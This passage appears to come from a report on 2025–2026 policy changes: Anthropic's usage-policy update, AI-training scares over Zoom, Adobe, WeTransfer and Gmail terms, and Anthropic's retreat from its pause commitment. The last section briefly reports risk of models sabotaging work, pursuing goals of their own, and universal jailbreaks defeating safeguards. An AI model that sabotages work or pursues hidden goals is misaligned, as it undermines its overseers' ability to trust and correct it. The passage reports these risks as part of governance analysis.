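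IBTimes UK raised the more practical question of how Anthropic will judge borderline conversations. The policy does not define "needless", and if Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by ending chats, Claude will be the first to decide whether a conversation breaks it. This criticism seems stronger than the mockery because it concerns how the rule will work, whatever anyone thinks about machine consciousness.

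Neither criticism changed the rule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) described it in the same terms on 2 November, and the clause now in force is the one Anthropic first announced.

### The rest of Anthropic's update

Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) told German product teams that the clause in the headlines was the least important part of the update for them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) similarly said the previous revision offered "greater clarity and detail". Cornelißen argues that clarifications still matter because customers and legal departments can hold a company to a rule once it is explicit.

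Some of the edits went beyond clarification. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the previous policy's ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", which the new policy omits. The new elections section covers deception, intimidation and disruption, such as fake statements from candidates or false information about how to vote. A campaign that uses Claude to write each voter a different, truthful appeal based on age, religion or past donations no longer breaks a specific rule.

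Other parts of the policy still limit how campaigns collect data. For instance, campaigns may not track people's online activities without their consent. But the rule against compiling personal profiles for sale or disclosure applies only when the profiles serve another prohibited use. Voter targeting is no longer listed as a prohibited use, so the rule seems not to cover profiles made for it.

The case for removing the ban is reasonable. Campaigns have long sent different leaflets to different households, and a rule against deception addresses the more obvious harm. But Claude can write a personal message for every voter very cheaply, and a message can exploit someone's fears without containing a false statement. OpenAI's October 2025 policy was much stricter and prohibited political campaigning altogether.

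Anthropic also changed its rules on automated publishing. The previous policy treated automatically generated content for outside readers as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure that AI was involved. The new list of 11 high-risk areas includes medicine, credit, housing and employment, but not publishing. The high-risk rules therefore no longer require a news site to have an editor review articles by Claude, although the bans on disinformation and fake outlets still apply.

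Rijo's comparison of the old and new enforcement rules shows that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act "if we learn" of a violation and now may act "if we suspect" one. Anthropic also added warnings and limits on use to the possible penalties, so some users may receive a milder response than before. People who feared losing an account over a rude message had more reason to worry about the change to "suspect" than about the cruelty clause, because it lowers the standard of proof for every rule in the policy.

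Many other changes made the policy stricter or more specific:

- When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone without a person approving its actions, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop the equipment. It must also stop or hold a safe state if the connection fails. Limits on such things as speed, force or dose have to work independently of the model.
- The surveillance rules now explicitly cover the analysis of old data, so an employer can't avoid them by searching stored chat logs to follow one worker.
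- The weapons rules name targeting and fire-control software, and the arming of drones.
- A new section on deceptive campaigns bars networks of fake sites that try to influence search engines and AI answers. Anthropic says its earlier policy already prohibited the wider activity, under several headings.

Anthropic's policy also contains a clause similar to OpenAI's. A qualified person must review individual legal or medical advice from Claude before it goes to someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI was used. Anthropic defines who counts as qualified and excludes general information and explanations of an existing diagnosis. No comparable rumour about Claude seems to have followed. The clearer drafting may have helped, but the cruelty clause may also have drawn most of the attention.

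### What the coverage emphasised

Fifteen articles about the update, each from a different outlet, give a rough idea of how much attention each change received. They are not a random sample, and the count below covers only the main subject of each headline. The fifteen include the articles above, as well as Prada's *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot* (2026), Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) and Southern's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* (2026).

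| Change | Previous policy | Policy from 12 November 2026 | Headlines (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty to Claude | No specific rule | Prohibited if sustained and needless | 12 |
| Fake sources aimed at search engines and AI answers | Scattered rules on deception | Specific prohibition | 2 |
| Personalised vote targeting | Prohibited | No specific prohibition | 0 |
| Automated publishing | High-risk: human review and disclosure | Not on the high-risk list | 0 |
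| Grounds for enforcement | Anthropic learns of a violation | Anthropic suspects a violation | 0 |

The remaining headline, Cornelißen's, is about the policy as a whole. Trade publications did report some of the overlooked changes below their headlines. Cornelißen included the end of the vote-targeting ban in a table on 9 October, and Southern's summary, published the same day, mentioned automated publishing. Rijo put both changes in the line beneath the headline, but that article appeared on 12 November, when the policy was already taking effect. These publications are read mostly by product teams, marketers and search specialists, so the news reached people who might use the new freedom more than it reached the voters affected.

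Some general coverage got the election change backwards. According to Shanklin's summary line, Anthropic was "tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms", and Goa listed election targeting among the rules that the update made stricter. Anthropic had loosened its rules on targeting, though the new bans on deception give some support to the idea that its election policy became tougher overall. The phrase "ahead of the midterms" was also misleading, because the new policy took effect nine days after Americans voted on 3 November.

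Reporters clearly misplaced their attention by leading with the cruelty rule. By Anthropic's account, that rule affects only extreme cases, while the enforcement change affects every user and the vote-targeting change could affect people who have never used Claude. The reporters' choice was understandable, because the cruelty rule was new, applied to anyone who talks to Claude, and raised a serious philosophical question that readers could grasp at once.

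Anthropic's election figures do little to fill the gap. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026), published six days after the policy announcement, drew on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.002% involved requests that broke Anthropic's election rules, or roughly five conversations if the percentage applies to the whole sample. It discusses use of the company's consumer app, whereas a campaign supplier would more likely build its own software on Claude. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that misuse had remained rare, even though more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting.

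The public pressure on Anthropic was thus mostly about whether people should treat software as if it had feelings, and the company kept its rule. There is little sign of pressure over vote targeting, automated publishing or enforcement on suspicion, and those changes took effect as planned. The next set of election figures will also be harder to compare with this one, because targeted appeals to individual voters broke the rules in force during the midterms, but in a later election Anthropic would count them as violations only if they broke another rule.

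## Terms of service and fears about AI training: Zoom, Adobe, WeTransfer and Gmail

Terms of service can give a company rights over what its users write, upload or say on a call, usually for mundane reasons. A file-sharing service has to copy a photographer's pictures to deliver them, and Adobe has to use customers' files to make thumbnails, as its chief strategy officer, Scott Belsky, pointed out in Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024). Company lawyers therefore tend to write a broad licence to use customers' work, and the same wording may also cover training an AI model.

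Between 2023 and 2025, many users of Zoom, Adobe, WeTransfer and Gmail came to believe that the company had given itself permission to train AI on their data. WeTransfer's terms, and arguably Zoom's, did allow roughly what people feared, but both companies said they were not doing it. The Adobe and Gmail wording that alarmed users did not mention training. Anyone can check a company's terms, though few people read them. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for what happens to their data.

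### Zoom and Adobe

Zoom's change went largely unnoticed for four months. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, compared archived copies of Zoom's terms and dated the new wording on AI to about 31 March 2023. The outcry came in early August, after the website Stack Diary reported on the new terms. CNBC reported that Zoom had added the wording on 27 July, so some of its readers presumably thought that critics had noticed it within days.

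The terms gave Zoom a permanent licence to use, modify and redistribute "Customer Content", according to the text quoted by ISACA, an association for IT professionals. Reporters disagreed about whether Zoom could train AI on that content. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) wrote that the terms allowed training on video calls. SiliconANGLE's *Zoom clarifies its AI data collection practices* (2023) reported that Zoom could train without permission only on "Service Generated Data", such as records of how people use the software, not on calls or chats.

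On 7 August Zoom answered that it did not train its models on audio, video or chat "without customer consent", and it added a sentence saying so to its terms. The next day a user in the Zoom Community forum thread *Updated Terms and Services* (2023) asked how people were supposed to give or refuse this consent. On 11 August Zoom removed the exception for consent. CIO Dive (2023) reported that the terms now ruled out using customers' calls, chats, attachments and similar material to train Zoom's own or anyone else's models. The Mozilla Foundation (2023), which campaigns on internet privacy, was relieved but still had questions about how Zoom and other platforms obtain consent.

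Adobe faced a scare in June 2024 over its wording about access to customers' content. The company wrote that it might look at this content "through both automated and manual methods, such as for content review", and it directed readers to a section on machine learning, according to ITPro's *Adobe clarifies new terms of service after AI model training concerns*. Customers took this to mean that Adobe could train Firefly, its image generator, on their work. Some also worried about files covered by confidentiality agreements, according to Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024).

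Adobe published the old and new wording side by side on 6 June and explained that it had added more human moderation. Complaints continued, and four days later Adobe promised to rewrite the terms (Thacker, 2024). On 18 June it issued a version that explicitly pledged not to train AI on customers' data. Axios called the original edits "largely unrelated" to training, so the public reaction overstated the change. Belsky nonetheless told PetaPixel that people were "justifiably concerned" because Adobe could have communicated more carefully (*Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve*, 2024).

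The pledge may be narrower than the Axios headline suggests. Adobe describes it as a commitment about Firefly, set out in two sections of its general terms. Adobe does train Firefly on pictures that contributors sell through Adobe Stock, which fall under a separate licence.

### WeTransfer's clause 6.3

WeTransfer is a Dutch file-sharing service popular with photographers, designers and other creative professionals. Its *Terms of Service* (2025), in the version dated 23 June, gave the company a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, transferable, sub-licensable license" to users' files. Clause 6.3 let it use the files to operate, develop, commercialise and improve its existing service and new technologies, "including to improve performance of machine learning models" that help with content moderation. It could also make derivative works from the files and display or perform them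 in public, and it did not have to pay users for any of these uses.

WeTransfer's clause applied to new users from early July, according to heise online's *Wetransfer wanted to grab rights to all files*, and was due to apply to existing users on 8 August. A DIYPhotography writer received the company's email about the new terms on 13 July and deleted it, according to the site's article *WeTransfer New ToS Cause an Uproar*. By 15 July, users were accusing WeTransfer of planning to train AI on their work.

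The clause mentioned AI models only for moderation, so WeTransfer could argue that it had never asked for broader rights. But the word "including" meant that moderation was only an example of a permitted use. Training an image generator on customers' photographs and then selling it would seem to fit "commercializing" and "new technologies". WeTransfer also had to follow its privacy policy, but that presumably protects personal data more than it protects other content, such as landscape photographs. People who feared that the text allowed AI training had therefore read it reasonably.

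Some reports claimed more than the terms said. The headline of Malwarebytes' *WeTransfer walks back clause that said it would train AI* (2025), for example, presented permission to train AI as a plan to do so.

WeTransfer replied on 15 July with a blog post and new terms, PPC Land reports. It assured users it did not train AI on uploaded files, according to TechRadar's *WeTransfer issues flurry of promises that it's not using your data*. It also admitted it had "been unclear", as Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* (2025) notes.

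Clause 6.3 is much shorter in the 15 July version of WeTransfer's *Terms of Service* (2025). WeTransfer deleted the reference to machine learning and the rights to commercialise files and to use them for new technologies. The licence is no longer expressly perpetual, transferable or sub-licensable. It still covers "operating, developing, and improving the Service", and heise online points out that companies can interpret "improving" in many ways. The licence would arguably still allow WeTransfer to train a moderation model on users' files.

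The new clause also contained no promise not to train AI on user content. The Guardian's headline the next day, *WeTransfer says user content will not be used to train AI* (2025), accurately reported the company's statement, but a reader could easily have assumed that the terms now included that promise. By the definitions used for the other cases, the edit was a partial reversal, because WeTransfer gave up rights it had claimed, whether or not it had ever meant to use them.

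The Next Web (2025) reports that some users suspected WeTransfer of testing how much it could get away with. The edits don't show whether the suspicion was right, since a company that had merely drafted carelessly would have deleted the same words.

WeTransfer's terms later came closer to promising not to train AI on users' content. The version of its *Terms of Service* (2026) dated 3 August opens with four short statements, including "Your content isn't used to train AI." The company added this line between June 2025 and August 2026, so the scare may have prompted it, but the timing doesn't prove that. The line's legal force is also uncertain, because it appears in an introduction above the numbered clauses and describes what WeTransfer does now. Clause 6.3 has the same wording as in July 2025.

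The 2025 rewrite also weakened the rules on notifying users of changes, and WeTransfer did not restore them on 15 July. Under the April 2024 terms, WeTransfer had to inform users before any material change, though a notice on its website was enough, and subscribers who rejected the change could get a partial refund. Under the newer terms for US users, it only has to take "reasonable measures" to inform them, such as putting a new date at the top of the page. Changes normally take effect as soon as WeTransfer posts them, and the clause on changes no longer mentions a refund. People worried about AI training had good reason to care about this edit, because it makes a future change to clause 6.3 easier to miss.

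### Gmail's smart features

Gmail's "smart features" scan messages for tasks such as sorting mail and suggesting wording. In November 2025 a warning spread that Google had started using these features to train AI on people's private emails.

Dave Jones, a technology YouTuber, posted on X that Gmail had "automatically OPTED IN" its users. TechSpot dates the post to 19 November, while PPC Land dates it to the 20th and puts its audience at 7.9 million. Malwarebytes, a security software company, published an article on 20 November. Its original web address, preserved in a repost on wanderingadventure.party, contains the claim that Gmail was reading people's emails and attachments "to train its AI". The wording in the article was slightly more cautious, beginning the claim with "Reportedly". Its author noted that the settings were not switched on in their own account.

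Windows Report's *Google is Quietly Letting Gmail Read Your Emails for AI Training* soon dropped that caution, crediting Malwarebytes but presenting the training as fact.

Google denied the story on 21 November. According to Vice, Google spokesperson Jenny Thomson told The Verge that the reports were misleading, and the Gmail account on X made the same points late that evening. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* quotes Google as saying that it had not changed anyone's settings, that the smart features had existed for years, and that it did not use Gmail content "to train our Gemini AI model".

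Malwarebytes corrected its article, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025), on 22 November and admitted that it had "contributed to a perfect storm of misunderstanding". The company explained that the settings were not new and that Google's documents did not appear to support the claim about training. It put part of the blame on Google, which had reworded the settings vaguely and moved them without much explanation. But Malwarebytes missed a sentence further down, which still tells readers to switch off the features in two places, "or AI training may continue".

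People confused using a model on an email with training a model on it. When Gemini, Google's AI model, summarises a message, it processes the text without changing the model. Training adjusts the model, which could then reproduce parts of what it had learned for somebody else. TechSpot reports that the text beside the Gmail setting asked users to let Google use their information to personalise their experience. That describes using a model on their information, not training one on it.

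A longer Google statement rules out less than the denial on X. In it, the company says it does not use data from Workspace, its group of office products that includes Gmail, to train the models behind Gemini, Search and other systems "outside of Workspace without permission", according to California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool*. This wording does not rule out training models for use inside Workspace, and does not explain what counts as permission. On the available evidence, the report that Google was training Gemini on private mail was a false alarm, but nobody outside the company can easily check whether it uses Workspace data in the ways the statement does not rule out.

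### The lawsuit over Gemini

A lawsuit added to the confusion, as Malwarebytes noted in its correction. Thomas Thele, a Gmail user, had sued Google before the rumour spread, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported on the case on 12 November. Thele accused Google of giving Gemini access to private messages by switching it on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, in breach of a 1967 California law against secretly recording private communications.

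According to The National Law Review, the complaint dates the switch to 10 October and notes that the setting's text still began "When you turn this setting on, you agree". If the allegation is true, Google treated people as having agreed to a setting they had never turned on. The allegation also contradicts Google's assurance that it had not changed anyone's settings. Even after its correction, Malwarebytes noted that users' experiences of the default seemed to vary.

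Google asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, arguing that the plaintiffs had not alleged any access to their data or any harm, according to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*. Judge Noel Wise dismissed it on 7 July. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that the two plaintiffs had not shown that Gemini had affected their data. The lawyer Vivian Wen adds that they also could not get an order against future tracking, partly because they could turn the feature off.

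Wise gave the Gmail users 21 days to amend their complaint. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that the amended complaint again accused Google of enabling the feature by default while presenting it as a choice. The July ruling did not decide whether Google had changed the default.

The ruling creates a practical problem for users who know what a company is allowed to do but not what it has done. Wise wanted to know what Gemini had done with the plaintiffs' own messages, but Google holds most of that information. Customers who object to a clause in public, as WeTransfer's did, don't have to prove that the company ever used it.

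### What users gained

The four companies' responses differed in how far they bound the company.

| Company | Did the disputed text allow AI training on users' content? | What the company said about its conduct | What it then published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Arguably | No training on calls or chats without consent | A promise in its terms not to train on customer content |
| Adobe | Not expressly | Firefly never trained on customer content | A promise in its terms not to do so |
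| WeTransfer | Yes, on a natural reading | No training on uploaded files | A narrower licence, and later a statement above the terms |
| Google (Gmail) | No | No training of Gemini on Gmail content | A denial |

The Zoom and Adobe cases suggest that an uncertain or mistaken reading of a company's terms can lead to a real protection for users. Sceptics can reply that the companies only wrote down what they were already doing. If the companies' statements were true, the new terms didn't change how they treated anyone's files.

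The reply is right about the companies' conduct at the time, but a written promise is worth more than it suggests. A customer could sue over a broken promise in the terms more easily than over a change in an unwritten practice. A company that wants to start training also has to delete the promise first, and somebody may notice. Zoom's final wording ruled out training even with consent, which went further than the practice the company had described. WeTransfer's users also benefited, even if the company had no plans for AI, because a perpetual, transferable licence could have passed to a later owner with different plans.

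WeTransfer could remove these protections, since it can change its terms at its "sole discretion". US regulators have warned companies against quietly loosening their data practices, but users would first have to notice the change.

Google could flatly deny the claim against it, as OpenAI did with the rumour about medical advice, and the denial answered most of the public complaint. *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail* (Shein, Underhill and Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Google was still giving the same assurance in April 2026. But users can gain something even when they misread a change. Adobe's customers were largely wrong about the edits to its terms and still got a pledge. Adobe may have given way because its customers pay for the software and make their living from the files they create with it. The pledge also required little change from a company that already trained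 Firefly on licensed pictures.

The scares have influenced how some companies write their terms. Bloomberg Government reports that Adobe now publishes plain summaries of its changes. The video editor CapCut put up a page in 2025 explaining what had and hadn't changed in its terms. Mozilla went further after a backlash over its web browser, Firefox. On 1 March 2025 it limited its licence to "doing as you request" with what people type into the browser (Wheeler, 2025, *Firefox clarifies data licensing rights over user input*). Elizabeth Shirley, a lawyer who drafts such policies, told Bloomberg Government that the law had changed somewhat, "but the main thing I see is that people are demanding it". Not every company has learned from the scares, as the dispute over Meta's crawling terms showed in October 2026.

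## Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had committed to stop training or releasing new models whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. Reports of the change were broadly true, unlike the rumours about ChatGPT's medical advice and about Gmail. People argued about how firm the commitment had been, and whether Anthropic had broken a promise or revised a plan. Much of the answer is in earlier versions of the policy.

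### The promise of 2023

In the first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of US laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting on their own. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and stricter conditions for release. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its protections, it would "pause the scaling" or delay new releases.

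Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model every three months, to catch improvements made after training, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms. If a test found warning signs of the next level and the protections against theft weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume once the protections were in place or, if the test turned out to be too cautious, after designing new tests and updating the policy. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

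Anthropic wrote that the policy would "evolve over time", and the board could amend it. But Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting the tests.

Anthropic also said it could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic would consult governments first and publish its case as far as possible. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, called this exception "a narrow case". Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote meant to prevent a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from its own models would not become acceptable because other companies' models posed the same risk.

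Anthropic staff described the policy in firm terms. On the day it took effect, one employee, Hatfield-Dodds (2023), was "delighted that Anthropic has formally committed" to it.

### A wider escape clause

Anthropic loosened the escape clause in October 2024. A footnote in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The other developer no longer had to be a rogue state, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the total risk, though a year earlier it had rejected the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and to press the US government to regulate.

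Anthropic's changelog entry for version 2.0 has eleven headings, and none covers the new exception. In the entry's introduction, Anthropic says the update maintained "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Someone who read the changelog but skipped the footnotes would have concluded that the pause was as firm as before.

Version 2.0 also made a pause less likely in practice. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as switching to a weaker model for certain topics. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if the substitutes failed. It would still delay training equally capable models until it met the ASL-3 security standard.

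Anthropic reported several lapses when it released this version. Its latest tests had run three days late, and some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one reader called part of the new version "slightly worse than the old policy". The old policy had required Anthropic to stop offering a model to new customers if it proved more dangerous than the tests had shown.

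Anthropic described its next two revisions as minor. In version 2.1 (March 2025), it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That promise had been a main element of the 2023 policy, but Anthropic now thought it added "unnecessary complexity".

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves its security standard had to stop. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights, so the standard no longer covered an employee with such access who worked for no foreign government.

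Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards for anyone who uses it, than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible for that danger, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it had corrected a mistake or made its own task easier.

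### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a complete rewrite. The table compares its main provisions with those of version 2.2.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Restrict training and release if required safeguards are missing, with an exception if competitors lack them | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards |
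| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required |
| Protection of weights against foreign states | Expected for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring a written safety case | One threshold, close to the higher of the old two |
| Published risk assessment | Summaries of reports when a model comes out | Risk Report every three to six months, also covering some internal models |
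| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

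Anthropic kept some commitments to delay. The remaining commitments concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will hold back until its own are at least as good. A third commitment, to try to match any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at reasonable cost, does not require a delay. None of these commitments would stop Anthropic if careless competitors were close behind, which is the situation it says it fears most.

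The headlines were about the pause, but the change to the rules on automated research could have mattered sooner. A model crossed the lower of the old thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before abolishing the threshold, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

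Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and Williams and Freund note that Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. Even so, Anthropic had dropped a specific duty shortly before the company might have had to perform it, whereas it might never have had to pause.

The new reports give outsiders more to examine. Anthropic must explain in them why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and must discuss certain models that it uses only internally. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and it must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

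### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

In its announcement, Anthropic added that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but evidence this uncertain was unlikely to do so. Federal politics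 had also moved towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's last reason was that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited as an example a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security level 5, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations is mostly the less demanding level 4. Level 4 may still be too costly for a company racing its competitors, but RAND's finding about level 5 doesn't show that.

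Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old rules, one that doesn't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to take very expensive measures or even pause. A rule meant to make Anthropic careful could therefore have made its risk assessments less honest. This is a good argument for separating the assessment from the penalty, but a weaker one for removing the penalty, because a company that assesses itself still has commercial reasons to find the risk acceptable.

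### What reporters wrote

TIME broke the news at 3 pm Eastern on the day of the release, under the headline "Exclusive: Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge". Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a wiki entry on the article, reproduces passages in which TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". They quote Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on why "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

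The headline was accurate, since Anthropic had made the commitment in the first version of its policy, repeated it for more than two years and now removed it. The headline left out the ASL-3 protections that stayed, the new reports and the remaining commitments to delay. But it was clearer than Anthropic's own announcement, which presented the change as separating the company's plans from its advice to the industry and never used the word "pause". In the dated log on its website, Anthropic called version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and mentioned only the new roadmaps and reports. A customer who relied on these two pages might not have realised that the commitment was gone.

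*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) was the most precise. It summarizes the old rule as a commitment to halt development if models "outpace" safety procedures, which is close to the 2023 wording, and "narrows" in the title allows for the cases in which Anthropic would still delay. It also gives Anthropic's argument about competition near the top.

Other outlets made the old promise sound stricter than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described a "binary trigger" that stopped training unless Anthropic "could be certain that AI would be safe". The policy had only ever required safeguards that kept risk at an acceptable level, and from 2024 Anthropic could use temporary substitutes for them.

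Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) called the commitment "binding" and reported that the decision to continue would now be at the company's discretion. But the old policy already left it to Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The commitment was binding only in that breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic.

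Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* overstated the scope of the pledge, describing it as a promise never to train an AI system without guaranteeing in advance that the safety measures were adequate. The rule restricted only models that approached or passed a danger threshold, and under the 2023 policy Anthropic could start a training run and test the model along the way. The full headline placed the change "Amid Threats from the U.S. Department of Defense", which suggests that the threats caused it. Anthropic did not give the threats as a reason, and the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it since February 2025.

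All of these outlets reported correctly that Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to stop. Their coverage was an unusual kind of overstated change, because it made the loss look larger by exaggerating what had existed before.

### Who misread whom

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 and had helped METR devise the idea of such policies in 2023. In a post on the day of the release, Karnofsky wrote that the first version had always been a draft to improve on. He said the policy was meant to put pressure on companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy and create agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim. METR's original proposal had also suggested that companies include exceptions for cases where less careful competitors pushed ahead.

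But Karnofsky accepted that people had easily taken the policy as an unconditional commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He had come to think that such commitments were never a good idea, and wished the original policy had not suggested one so strongly.

On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, critics replied that Anthropic had encouraged people to believe the policy was binding. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had called it binding and told the critic to hold the company to it. This critic argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when other companies accepted similar rules, it could have said so in the policy. Another critic had expected a "living document" to change in details, such as which safeguards it required, but to keep the rule that gave the policy its purpose. This critic added that people had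 made career decisions based on that rule.

Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such accounts but had seen few specifics about who promised what or who relied on it. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at will, because this revision had taken about a year of work.

Part of the disagreement was about what a commitment means. One defender of Anthropic pointed out that the old text had clearly described when the company would pause, and argued that a later change to the text was a separate matter. A critic answered that the text had never included the most important condition, which was that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still thought a pause was wise, because otherwise they would change the rule.

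Outsiders cannot easily check the private conversations, but the documents support each side for a different period. People who read the 2023 version as a firm promise to pause were right. Anthropic had planned its finances around a pause, and the policy's escape clause did not cover ordinary competition. After October 2024, a careful reader could have known that the promise depended on competitors, but the exception was in a footnote, and near the beginning of the document Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment.

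Anthropic itself seems to have forgotten the footnote. In the introduction to version 3.0, it wrote that the previous policy had required safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", although the footnote had allowed Anthropic to take other developers' safeguards into account. The reporters, and the critics who took the commitment as unconditional, were therefore reading it as Anthropic had summarized it.

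There is no sign that Anthropic broke the commitment to pause while it was in force, although it had admitted lapses in its testing. It followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and Karnofsky denied that dangerous models had prompted the change. But a promise to pause is useful only if it still exists when a company would prefer to carry on. Anthropic removed the promise before then, after encouraging people to rely on it, so "drops" was a fair word. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits rather than treat every loosening as bad. That is reasonable for a change to a test interval, but it is a bigger request when the company is loosening the one rule that could have stopped it.

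### A second reading at GovAI

Williams and Freund had a "rather negative" first reaction to version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause. The headline was right about that, but they became more positive after studying the new version more closely.

Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they knew about the escape clause, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than others did. In their view, Anthropic would have fallen behind, by its own reasoning, if it had kept and honoured the commitment. If it had kept the commitment and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They preferred what Anthropic did, which was to drop the commitment openly, give its reasons and publish more about its risks. They also valued the coverage of internal models, since a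 model can be dangerous before its release, and they stressed that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

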